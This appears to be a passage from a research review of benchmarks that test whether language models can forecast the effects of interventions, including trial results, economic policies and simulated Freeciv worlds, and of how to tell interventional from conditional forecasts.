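The last row gives the score a forecaster would get by ignoring the condition and so predicting that every treatment has no effect. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower, which is good evidence that current models take the condition into account when it is a treatment in a trial.

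Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within about 0.05 SD of the reported effect, which is less than one point on the test in the example. But the effects were also small. The root mean square of the reported effects since May was 0.20 SD, compared with about 0.15 SD for Astra's errors. Some of the error comes from noise in the trials' estimates. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.032 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast.

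The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for every model except GPT-5.1, for which the figure was 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a user could tell which forecasts to trust less.

Most of the error came from a few papers. In 16 combinations of model and paper, the squared error was above 0.10, about five times Astra's average. A few papers also account for much of the models' lead over the baselines. Over the whole sample, GPT-5.5's squared error was 57% lower than the better baseline's, but without the four papers released in January it was 29% lower. Those four papers had unusually large effects, which the models predicted much better than the baselines did.

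Vivalt did not ask people the same questions. The nearest substitute is Vivalt's predictions for a set of older trials, each based on other trials of the same kind of programme. Their squared error was 0.095, but the older trials had larger effects, and rescaling to match the trials since May reduces the error to 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

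Leaked results probably don't explain the models' success. Vivalt excluded any paper with an earlier sign of its findings, such as a seminar abstract or a remark to a journalist. The models still beat the baseline after Vivalt removed the half of the papers they had forecast best. But a few plans contained strong hints. One plan, for a study of discrimination by nursing homes, reported that a pilot had found racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points. When Vivalt dropped all papers with pilot results or similar information, Astra's squared error rose to 0.025, still well below the baseline's 0.042.

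The trials in the sample may be easier to forecast than average, since Vivalt favoured trials with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer. A policymaker's question is usually much shorter than a trial plan.

### Why trials can't reveal the other error

Randomized trials can reveal that a model ignores the condition, but they are poorly suited to revealing that it treats an action as evidence. When researchers assign the treatment at random, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal. A model that always gave conditional forecasts, and had no notion of an intervention, would still be right as long as it knew the assignment was random. Vivalt's models had this information, because the plans describe how the researchers will assign treatments, and one question is about purchases by "a randomized visitor".

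Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show what can happen when a prompt leaves this out. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer in a grocery store and asked whether it would buy a product at a given price. They tested 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. In a matching survey of 991 Americans, fewer people were willing to buy as the price rose, but the model's simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell.

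Its other answers suggest that this happened because the model treated the price as evidence about the shop. When Gui and Toubia asked it to describe more of the scene, a higher price led it to report that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more, and that the product would keep for longer. These are sensible guesses about a real shop, where a high price often means that everything is expensive. But a manager who raises one product's price doesn't change what competitors charge or what customers paid last month.

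Gui and Toubia attribute the errors to an ambiguous prompt. It could mean "what does the customer do when the price happens to be $5?" or "what does the customer do if someone sets the price to $5?", and no model can answer both correctly with one number. Telling the models that the price was drawn at random reduced the error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also included the range of prices and an instruction to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer, so the mention of randomisation may not explain all of the improvement. Even with the new prompt, GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of a purchase was 0.40, down from 0.53.

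These models are old, and a newer one might treat a question about prices as coming from someone who is considering changing them. Vivalt's results don't show whether newer models do this, because the plans made the intended change explicit.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A model can also predict people's answers quite well and still misjudge how a treatment changes them. The predicted effect is the difference between two predictions, one with the treatment and one without, so errors that are the same in both cancel out. A model that overestimates support for a policy by 20 points both with and without a treatment gets the effect exactly right. A model that is 2 points too high with the treatment and 2 points too low without it predicts the answers much better but overestimates the effect by 4 points.

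*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But their predictions of the treatments' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' predictions.

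A prompt that made the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimates of the treatments' effects less accurate. Adding examples of similar people's answers to the prompt improved all three models' predictions of individual answers, but raised Claude 3 Haiku's error on the treatments' effects on behaviour from 8 to 44 points. Overall, the models did worst on behaviour. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation in GPT-4o mini's simulations was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The model seems to have predicted that people who change their minds also change what they do.

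Even when estimating P(Y | X), a model does better on some outcomes than others. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how many people's data a statistical model would need to predict as well as GPT-4. To predict whether an American owns a home from their age, job and other characteristics, it would need data from at least 590 people. The lower bound was about 20 for hourly wages, and the number was essentially zero for smoking. The paper also describes how to apply the measure to treatment effects, but these figures are for ordinary conditional predictions.

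### Effects of policies that nobody randomised

Most government policies never go through a randomised trial, so economists study them by looking for situations that resemble one. For example, if a government supports rural grocery stores that score above a threshold, stores just above and just below it should be similar in other ways. Economists can then estimate the effect of the support by comparing the two groups.

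*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,490 such findings from leading economics and finance journals, along with some from randomised trials. The researchers described each study's setting to a model and asked whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. The best models got about 84% right. The risk that models remembered the results was greater than in Vivalt's study, because most of the papers were already public, but in one task the models did about as well on papers published after their cut-offs.

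The models did badly when the published study had found no significant effect. Averaged over all 19 models and several tasks, they recognised only 19% of these cases. They expected a policy to matter when the study had found no clear effect, which is roughly the opposite of ignoring the condition. Journals may have encouraged this by publishing striking effects more readily than null results.

The models also relied too much on precedent. Lee and colleagues sometimes showed them the finding of a related study, such as the effect of subsidies on the take-up of insurance in a Chinese province, before asking about a similar policy elsewhere. When the two studies had reached different results, seeing the related finding lowered the models' accuracy from 56% to 44%. Three economists who answered a few of these questions got 47% right, against 36% for the commercial models on the same questions,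 but the sample was too small to judge with much confidence who is better.

Political assumptions may also affect the answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, picked out 878 findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results and one side was right. On average, 20 models got 70% right when the evidence favoured intervention and 60% when it favoured markets, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. Some of the gap could come from sensible guessing rather than bias. The evidence favoured intervention in 58% of the cases, so an unsure forecaster would do best to guess that side, and the models chose it only slightly more often than the evidence supported it.

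Questions like these could show whether models treat policies as evidence, because the correlation and the effect sometimes point in opposite directions, as with the pause. But the published scores don't separate those cases from the rest.

### Can models design a study of a policy?

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study to measure a policy's effects, rather than asking them what the effects were. It uses 744 published studies of policies in areas such as tax, health and education. The model reads a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, and then proposes a study. It has to choose a statistical method, define the groups to compare, pick the outcome and the factors to control for, and explain its reasoning. A grader compares the proposal with the published design and awards up to 45 points, which Shi and colleagues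 convert to a scale from 0 to 1.

The main test used 74 papers from 2025, to limit how much models could rely on memory. GPT-5.1 did best, with a score of 0.578. A system in which several copies of a model propose, test and criticise designs raised the score to 0.665.

These scores are some evidence of whether a model recognises confounding, because researchers choose a method to avoid mistaking the circumstances that led to a policy for its effects. They don't measure whether the model can predict those effects. GPT-5.1 scored 0.493 on choosing a method, which Shi and colleagues describe as 49.3% accuracy. It could have scored 57% by always answering *difference-in-differences*, the method used in 42 of the 74 papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not.

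GPT-5.1 may have noticed the confounders and still scored low. There is often more than one sound way to study a policy, and a model loses points for proposing a different one from the published paper's. A fairer test of understanding would check whether the proposed comparison removes the confounding, whatever the method.

### From a trial to a national policy

Suppose a model could forecast the effect of a pause on AI training as accurately as GPT-6 Astra forecasts the results of trials. In the invented example, imposing a pause lowers the risk of disaster from 0.078 to 0.054, an effect of about 0.09 SD. Astra's average error in the trials since May was 0.098 SD. An error of that size could hide the pause's benefit completely or make it look twice as large.

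Models would probably forecast the effects of a national policy less accurately than the results of a trial. A trial usually changes the situation of a small group while the rest of the economy carries on as before. If coaching helps 500 job seekers, some may be taking jobs that other people would have got, so coaching everyone would do less good than the trial suggests. Companies, courts and foreign governments also react to a national policy in ways they would not react to an experiment. For example, a pause on AI training in the United States might lead companies to move their training abroad, and a forecaster would have to predict that too.

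A question about a national policy also doesn't specify random assignment, as a trial plan does, so a model may treat the policy's adoption as evidence about the conditions that led to it. Of the 39 studies in Vivalt's pool, 37 were randomised. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are closer to ordinary policymaking, but two studies are too few to show whether models forecast such policies as well as they forecast trials. Researchers cannot randomise a national policy such as a pause across copies of the United States, but they can do something similar in a simulated world.

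## How do models do in simulated worlds where both branches can be played out?

A player can save a computer game and continue it twice, once as it was and once with one thing changed. Researchers can do the same to check a forecast of what an action would do against a run of the game in which somebody took that action. Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to build ForecastBench-Sim, which they described in June 2026. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilizations found cities, research technologies and fight.

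### How ForecastBench-Sim works

1. Computer-controlled civilizations play the first 60 turns.
2. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60, with maps, a list of events, and tables of each civilization's gold, cities and technologies. In one game, the Komi had 19 cities and 261 gold, while two of their four rivals held no territory.
3. The forecaster gives probabilities for later events, such as the Komi having more than 25 cities at turn 240. The questions cover turns 90 to 270.
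4. For an interventional question, the researchers copy the saved game from turn 60, change one thing in the copy and tell the forecaster about the change. The forecaster then answers questions about the changed world.
5. The computer plays on from the original and from the copy, and the researchers score the forecasts against what happened.

Step 3 asks for P(Y) and step 4 for P(Y | do(X)).

The game is hard to forecast even without a condition. Nine models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.220 (GPT-5.1) and 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, where answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had no trouble reading the reports. Ten people who tried 24 numerical questions did about as well as they would have by spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers.

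### Two changes to the game

Lee and colleagues have tried two interventions so far. One switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other gave a civilization 500 gold, more than anyone owned at turn 60 in the game described above. They compared the forecasts each model made without knowing about the change, and those it made after learning of it, with what happened in the changed world.

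All nine models made better forecasts in both pilots after learning of the change. The average improvement was 0.029 to 0.057 Brier points for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, depending on the model.

A model that ignored the condition would have made the same forecast twice and gained nothing. The pilots therefore suggest that models from 2025 took the condition into account, although the same institute had reportedly found that models did poorly on conditional questions about the real world.

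The gains don't show how well the models understood the changes. On some questions, about how much gold a civilization will have, a model can improve its answer just by adding 500. A model could also gain by becoming less confident whenever a question contains an "if". Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 every time, so moving them all towards 0.5 would have improved its score, whatever the condition was.

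### The placebo test

Lee and colleagues tested whether the conditional wording itself affected forecasts, using another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty condition that changed nothing in the game, so the "if" alone made almost no difference. With the real condition, the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, more than twice as bad and worse than answering 0.5 to everything.

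This can be true even though the pilots showed gains, because the pilots compare two forecasts of the same world, while the placebo test compares forecasts of different worlds.

Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance that the Komi will be the richest civilization at turn 150. In the original game they are, so the forecast scores 0.09. In the copy, the Komi become a republic, and the model lowers its forecast to 0.6 after learning of the switch. They are not the richest at turn 150, so this forecast scores 0.36. That is four times as bad as the first score, but taking the switch into account still helped, because a forecast of 0.7 would have scored 0.49 in the copy.

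Lee and colleagues don't report how Claude Opus 4.5's original forecasts scored in the world with the republic. If they scored 0.41, say, then learning of the switch improved the forecasts by 0.05, much as it did for the nine models in the pilot. If they scored 0.17, the switch hardly affected the outcomes, and the model did much worse because it expected large effects.

They conclude from the placebo test that the score changed because of the condition's content, not just the presence of an "if". Without the missing figure, even the placebo test doesn't show that the model responded to the condition. If becoming a republic changed the outcomes enough, a model that repeated its original forecasts would also have scored much worse.

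### The missing comparison

Civilizations in Freeciv also become republics without anyone editing the game, and those that do may differ from the rest. For example, a civilization normally has to discover a technology called The Republic first. This favours civilizations that invest in research, which may be richer for reasons other than their government. So seeing a civilization become a republic on its own could raise the probability that it will be rich by more than editing the game to make it a republic would.

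Researchers could measure the first of these, P(rich | republic), by running many games and counting what share of republics are rich. Lee and colleagues describe this observational part of the benchmark but did not include it in the June 2026 release. So they had not scored models on the same event both as evidence and as an action, the comparison that would show whether a model confuses the two.

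The gains in the pilots don't show that a model answered the right question. Suppose a civilization has a 40% chance of becoming the richest. This chance would be 50% if someone made it a republic, and it is 55% among civilizations that become republics by themselves. A model that treats the action as evidence about the civilization will raise its forecast from 40% to 55%. Because 55% is closer than 40% to the correct answer of 50%, learning of the change will make the model more accurate on average, even though it answered the wrong question.

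### A larger test on the same game

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in October, with 475 Freeciv worlds and 11 models. They continued each suitable saved game several times, including once unchanged, once with a real edit and once with a placebo edit. The real edits included destroying large cities, granting a technology and making a leader much more aggressive. The placebo edits looked similar but should have had little effect. For example, they destroyed small cities or raised a leader's aggression by 3 points instead of 90.

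The models forecast quantities such as the size of an army, with and without the edit. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect that the model predicted, and the difference between the two continuations is the effect that occurred. Li and colleagues summarise the errors in a score they call *capture*:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

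If an edit adds 10 units to an army, a model that predicts 10 more scores 1, and a model that predicts no effect scores 0. A model that predicts 25 more has the direction right but is off by 15, so it scores −0.5.

The table shows results for some of the models when they could see the whole map. The last two columns show how much each model changed its forecasts on average, scaled so that different quantities can be compared.

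| Model | Direction right | Capture | Change after a real edit | Change after a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 76% | 0.13 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Without the manual, 10 of the 11 models got the direction of the effect right more than half the time. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, often failed to give a usable answer. But all 11 had negative capture, meaning their predictions of the effects were worse than predicting that every edit would do nothing. Claude Opus 5 reached a capture of 0.01 in a version where it was shown only what one civilization could see.

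The models did respond to the condition, but they changed their forecasts about as much for an edit that should hardly matter as for one that should matter a lot. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to edits.

Random variation between answers could be another cause. The forecasts with and without an edit came from separate prompts, and in the consistency tests described earlier, models often gave different probabilities in different chats. Such variation would change the forecasts equally after real and placebo edits and add to the errors in the predicted effects. To separate it from overreaction, one would have to ask the same model the unedited question twice and compare the answers.

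With a manual describing the game's rules and how the computer players behave, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its capture from −0.60 to 0.13 and almost stopped reacting to placebos. But it also answered the questions with and without the edit in one session. Knowledge of the game may have prevented overreaction, or answering in one session may have kept the two forecasts consistent.

Inconsistent answers are probably not the whole explanation. In a smaller experiment, five models wrote programs that simulated the world, and Li and colleagues ran each program 50 times. Averaging over the runs should remove much of the random variation, yet four of the models predicted effects less accurately this way than with ordinary reasoning. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from −0.53 to −0.24. The other four presumably wrote programs that simulated the game incorrectly.

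The models might also have read some edits as evidence. One prompt describes its edit as "Hannibal Barca acquires the technology The Republic." This doesn't say that someone gave him the technology, so a model could infer that he has been investing in research and will soon discover more. The published scores don't show whether any model did this.

### Luck makes the two branches differ

Comparing two continuations of a saved game doesn't show the exact effect of an edit. Freeciv uses random numbers, for example to decide battles, and an edit can change which event gets which number. A civilization may then lose a city in one continuation and keep it in the other by chance. Even after placebo edits, 44% of the quantities Li and colleagues compared differed between the two continuations. They estimate that a forecaster who knew the true effect of every edit would have a capture of only about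 0.39.

Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often an event happens. This would make the scores depend less on chance, as adding participants does for a trial's results.

Luck can't explain the negative scores, however, because a forecast of no effect scores 0 however much luck is involved. Nearly all the models did worse than that, which is surprising because the models in Vivalt's study of real trials clearly beat a forecast of no effect. Three differences may account for this. Vivalt asked for the effect itself, whereas Li and colleagues subtract one forecast from another, so mistakes in both can add up. A trial averages over many people, while each game result compares just two continuations. The models had also read a great deal about schools and job seekers, but Li and colleagues had altered Freeciv's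 code to make leaders' personalities matter more, so even an expert on the game could have misjudged some of the edits.

So these scores are weak evidence about how well models would predict the effects of a real policy. Li and colleagues find that models with a higher combined score on their benchmark also do better on real-world forecasting leaderboards, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.95. But none of the leaderboards tests interventions, each correlation is based on only four to six models, and in three of the four comparisons a general index of AI capability predicted the leaderboard scores better than the benchmark did.

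Newer models may be better at predicting effects. GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score, 36.6 against 29.5 for Claude Opus 5, though on only 60 decision points. That score also covers ordinary forecasts and guesses about hidden facts, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6 Astra is at predicting effects.

### Would a different past action have changed things?

Randomness also makes it hard to score a counterfactual. If a civilization lost a war in Freeciv, replaying the war with a larger army would change the luck as well as the army. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small worlds with no randomness, so rerunning one with a different past action shows exactly what would have happened.

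A model controls one character in a simulated world. Before each action, it predicts everything that will change before its next turn, and is then shown what changed. It must also predict what would have changed if the character had acted differently earlier. A prediction is correct only if it gives the right feature of the world and its exact new value. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a change or predicts one that doesn't happen.

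Qwen-3.8-Max scored 0.59 at predicting what its own actions would lead to, the best of the eight models, but 0.47 on the counterfactual questions. Kimi K3 scored 0.54 on the first task and 0.59 on the second, and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.49 and 0.32. Chen and colleagues conclude that predicting how a world will develop and predicting what another action would have changed are separate abilities.

The evidence for this is thin. The test has only six worlds, and Kimi K3's result comes from a single round. The two rankings of the eight models also have a rank correlation of about 0.6, so a model that is good at one task tends to be good at the other. The scores show that models often get counterfactuals wrong even after seeing what happened. But a model also loses points for getting the size of a change wrong, so a low score doesn't mean it misunderstood the question.

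### Forecasting beyond what the record shows

Forecasting the effects of something as new as a pause on AI training means learning from smaller changes and extending the pattern. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 37,665 numerical tasks created from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks.

Each task begins with a long record of some quantity, such as a server's power use. At certain points in the record, one to five inputs change temporarily. The model sees these changes and their results, learns what the inputs will do next, and forecasts the quantity.

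For example, suppose a server normally draws 150 watts. The record shows that its power use peaked at about 197 watts when its processor speed doubled, and at 290 watts when the speed rose to four times normal. In a *Replay* task, the speed again rises to four times normal, so the model can copy what happened before. In a *Novel* task, it rises to ten times normal. The benchmark's formula then gives a peak of about 570 watts, which a model can work out by extending the line through the two earlier peaks.

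Ashok and colleagues measure skill as the improvement over a naive forecast that repeats the last recorded value. The naive forecast doesn't use the inputs, so it is much like a forecast that ignores the condition. A skill of 0% means a forecast is no better than the naive one, and 100% means it has no error.

| Forecaster | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
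| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (specialised forecasting model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The two language models did better overall than seven models built for forecasting or for tables of numbers. Across all forecasters, skill ranged from 48% to 85% on Replay tasks and from −7% to 50% on Novel ones. Even Claude Opus 4.8 lost 34 percentage points when the inputs went beyond the range in the record.

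That drop was mostly due to tasks in which several inputs changed together. With one input, both language models had a skill of 75% on Novel tasks. With five, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15%, behind the best specialised model at 27%. Some of these tasks can't be solved by any forecaster. If five inputs always change together and the record contains only one or two such changes, a forecaster can't tell how much each input contributed. Longer records helped. Claude Opus 4.8's skill on Novel tasks rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past changes rose from one to 64.

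The language models received only numbers with labels such as "covariate_1", so they could not use background knowledge about servers or traffic. The test is therefore a fair measure of learning from a record, but forecasting a pause would depend much more on background knowledge.

Ashok and colleagues used the simulators only for the normal course of events, and calculated the effect of each change with formulas based on how the real systems work. They had tried to play out both branches in the simulators, but some simulations failed and others went into states that nobody could have predicted from the record.

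WhatIf-Bench tests whether a model can extrapolate, but not whether it confuses evidence with action. Ashok and colleagues set the inputs from outside, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)), as in a randomised trial. Records from a real data centre would be confounded if, say, operators sped up the processors whenever demand surged. Ashok and colleagues leave such cases to future work. *TimeWorld* (Ni, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses records of real decisions, such as insulin doses and interest-rate changes, but it compares specialised forecasters, not chatbots.

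## Which benchmarks could reveal the confusion?

A test can reveal that a model answered the wrong question only if the right and wrong questions have different answers and the researchers know both answers. Most of the tests described so far fail at least one of these requirements.

| Kind of test | Ignoring the condition | Reading an action as evidence | Reading evidence as an action |
|---|---|---|---|
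| Live questions without a condition | No | No | No |
| Live conditional questions | Yes, with enough questions | No | Yes, with enough questions |
| Coherence checks | Only if the model does it inconsistently | No | Hardly ever |
| Formal causal problems | Yes | Yes, if the two answers differ | Yes, if the two answers differ |
| Predicting trial results | Yes | No, the two answers are equal | No, the two answers are equal |
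| Simulated worlds | Yes | Yes, if the test asks both questions | Yes, if the test asks both questions |

Giving the joint probability instead of the conditional one is an easier mistake to catch. It shows up in any test that scores conditional forecasts, because the joint probability is usually far too low.

Formal problems do well in the table, but they give the model both the quantity to calculate and the numbers to use. A simulated world could test for every error in a more realistic setting, though neither Freeciv benchmark does so yet.

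### What do ForecastBench and Metaculus ask?

ForecastBench once came close to testing conditional forecasts. The original version, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), released 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half were *combination questions*, the paired questions mentioned earlier, which asked for the probability of each of four outcomes: both events, only the first, only the second, and neither. They were meant to make forecasters consider which events go together. For example, a record high for the US stock market has little to do with Spain winning the World Cup, but a lot to do with a recession.

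These answers imply conditional forecasts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.06 to a recession with a record high and 0.24 to a recession without one. Its implied probability of a record high given a recession is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2. No pair is void, because the four answers imply a forecast for the second event whether or not the first happens.

People did not answer these questions, because Karger and colleagues wanted to spend their expensive experts' time on ordinary ones.

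By October 2025 the benchmark no longer included combination questions. Bastani and colleagues' announcement of the relaunched version describes 500 yes-or-no questions per round, half from prediction platforms and half generated from data, and doesn't mention combination questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists the fixed templates for the generated questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. None of the templates contains an "if". In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced new data questions, questions about ranges of values and a new round with superforecasters, but no conditional questions.

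The old answers are still available. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 8,556 ForecastBench questions with 22,162 yes-or-no parts, or about 4,500 pairs if every pair has four parts. The paper studied how to combine the forecasts of weaker models, but researchers could use the same data to score implied conditional forecasts.

Some of the pairs would be well suited to revealing the confusion. One template is for questions about whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date. Two stations often have the same weather, so a warm day at one is evidence of a warm day at the other, even though heating one wouldn't warm the other. Other pairs are almost unrelated, so ignoring the condition wouldn't hurt a model's score. The combination questions also never used the word "if", so the archive can't show how models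 interpret it, and the models that answered them are now old.

Paleka and colleagues avoided irrelevant pairs by having a model rate up to 2,000 candidates for relevance and keeping the top 200 for each consistency rule. They also released 3,000 consistency checks about events that resolve by 2028. Researchers could then score the conditional forecasts for accuracy as well as coherence, provided the conditions came true.

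Metaculus used only yes-or-no questions in its 2024 bot tournaments, and added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025. The spring 2026 tournament had the same three types. The organisers chose not to add conditional questions, although their bot template can already answer them.

### "Counterfactual" events in SocietyBench

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes its test as forecasting "counterfactual" social worlds, but the events in these worlds are the same as in real life. The benchmark uses five real stories, including the US dispute over TikTok and a tariff escalation. It replaces the names and shifts all the dates in each story by the same amount, up to 180 days. A model reads the story up to some date, then forecasts whether and when later events happen.

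This benchmark uses pastcasting, in which models forecast events that have already happened. The events are disguised, which is meant to stop models from recognising them and recalling how they ended. Models estimate P(Y), the unconditional probability of an outcome. GPT-5.5 came first with 75 points out of 100. Answering 50% to everything and guessing dates in the middle of the range would score about 50. GPT-5.5's score doesn't measure whether it could say what would have happened if, for example, a court had ruled the other way.

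### Why live conditional questions are slow

Because only one history happens, a live conditional question is void if its condition fails. This makes the test slow, as a calculation shows.

Suppose the true probability of an outcome given some condition is 0.15. A good forecaster says 0.15, and a confused one gives the unconditional probability, 0.25. If the outcome doesn't happen, the confused forecaster's Brier score is worse by

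0.25² − 0.15² = 0.04

If it does happen, the confused forecaster does better, because 0.25 was closer:

0.75² − 0.85² = −0.16

The expected gap is therefore

0.85 × 0.04 − 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.01

The gap on a single question varies much more than this. It differs by 0.20 between the two outcomes, so its standard deviation is

0.20 × √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.071

With n resolved questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.071 / √n, so the expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 204.

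If every condition is as unlikely as Claude Opus 5 judged a pause to be, only 1.5% of the questions will resolve, and the organisers must ask

204 / 0.015 = 13,600

Asking 13,600 questions on ForecastBench would take just over a year, even if it included no others. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, a tournament for human forecasters, had one conditional question a week, about 60 in total between October 2023 and December 2024. At that rate, 13,600 questions would take 260 years.

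Even these numbers are too low. If the expected gap is two standard errors, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of observing a gap of more than two standard errors, the organisers need about 410 resolved questions, or 27,000 in total. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that versions of a ForecastBench question for different dates may not be. Conditional questions have the same problem, since twenty questions about what follows a pause would all resolve in the same world, probably after the same shock.

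Larger errors are easier to detect. In the invented pause example, a forecaster who ignores the condition gives a probability of 0.076 instead of 0.32. About 60 resolved questions would be enough to detect an error of that size. But if each condition has only a 2.45% chance of being met, as the pause does, getting 60 resolved questions means asking about 2,400.

Organisers could also choose more likely conditions. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.15 if the condition is met and 0.25 if it isn't, and the condition has a 50% chance of being met. The unconditional probability is then 0.20, so ignoring the condition is a smaller mistake and takes about 820 resolved questions to detect. Half of the questions would resolve, so organisers would need to ask about 1,630, less than an eighth of the number for the rare condition. The disadvantage is that the benchmark would leave out the extraordinary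 events that policymakers often ask about.

Asking about both branches, as the Conditional Cup did, guarantees that one of them resolves. But when the condition is rare, the branch that resolves is nearly always the one where the condition wasn't met, and the conditional forecast for that branch is almost the same as the unconditional forecast.

Alexander says prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions because the refunds are a nuisance and the questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on ordinary market questions that hadn't yet resolved by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. That method would rarely work for conditional questions, because few of them have a crowd forecast to compare with.

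### Five questions about one world

A simulation can supply the true value of P(Y | do(X)) without the wait for real outcomes. A decisive test would use one simulated world with a known confounder and ask a model five questions about it, each in a separate conversation.

For example, suppose a Freeciv game is saved at turn 60. There is a 0.3 chance that a neighbour turns hostile to the Komi between turns 60 and 80, and the report that the model reads doesn't indicate whether this will happen. The Komi build city walls by turn 80 with probability 0.5 if the neighbour turns hostile and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the neighbour turns hostile, their chance of losing a city between turns 80 and 120 is 0.9 without walls and 0.7 with them. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3 without walls and 0.1 with them. Walls therefore lower the risk by 0.2 in both cases, but the Komi mostly build them when the neighbour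 has turned hostile.

| Question | Quantity | True value |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are the Komi to lose a city? | Unconditional | 0.44 |
| How likely are they to build walls and lose a city? | Joint | 0.11 |
| You learn at turn 80 that they have built walls. How likely are they to lose a city? | Conditional | 0.59 |
| Someone edits the game at turn 80 so that they have walls. How likely are they to lose a city? | Interventional | 0.28 |
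| The game continues as usual after turn 80. How likely are they to lose a city? | Empty condition | 0.44 |

In a real game, the researchers could measure these probabilities by replaying the saved game many times with different random numbers. The share of all replays in which the Komi lose a city gives the first value. The replays in which the Komi happen to build walls give the second and third. For the fourth, the researchers run another batch of replays and add the walls themselves at turn 80, whatever the neighbour is doing.

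They then check which true value is nearest to each of the model's answers. For the fourth question, an answer near 0.28 is right. One near 0.59 suggests that the model read the action as evidence, one near 0.44 that it ignored the condition, and one near 0.11 that it gave the joint probability. An answer near 0.28 to the third question would suggest that it read evidence as an action. The fifth question shows whether adding any condition at all changes the forecast.

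The researchers should pick worlds where the values are far apart, as they are here. The pause example would make a poor test because its unconditional and interventional probabilities are 0.076 and 0.054, so a model could easily give an answer between them by chance.

Even with well-separated values, a model could understand the fourth question and still answer 0.44 because it underestimated the effect of the walls. To check for this, researchers can also ask the model how likely the neighbour is to turn hostile, and how likely the Komi are to lose a city in each of the four situations. They can then work out what those probabilities imply for each question, and compare the model's answers with the implied values as well as the true ones. Potash's test used a similar method on short invented records.

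Single answers also vary too much to classify reliably. Averaging several would help, but perhaps not enough. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, the inconsistency between forecasts that should sum to 1 fell by only 42%. It would have fallen much further if the errors had been random. So the test needs several wordings and many different worlds as well as repeated runs.

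A tendency to answer "no" could also look like confusion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 out of 100 on SocietyBench's questions about events that did not happen, but only 46 on those about events that did. A model with this tendency might answer 0.45 where the right conditional forecast is 0.59, and so appear to ignore the condition. Asking half of the time whether the Komi will keep all their cities would expose the tendency, because answering "no" to that question raises the implied risk of losing a city instead of lowering it.

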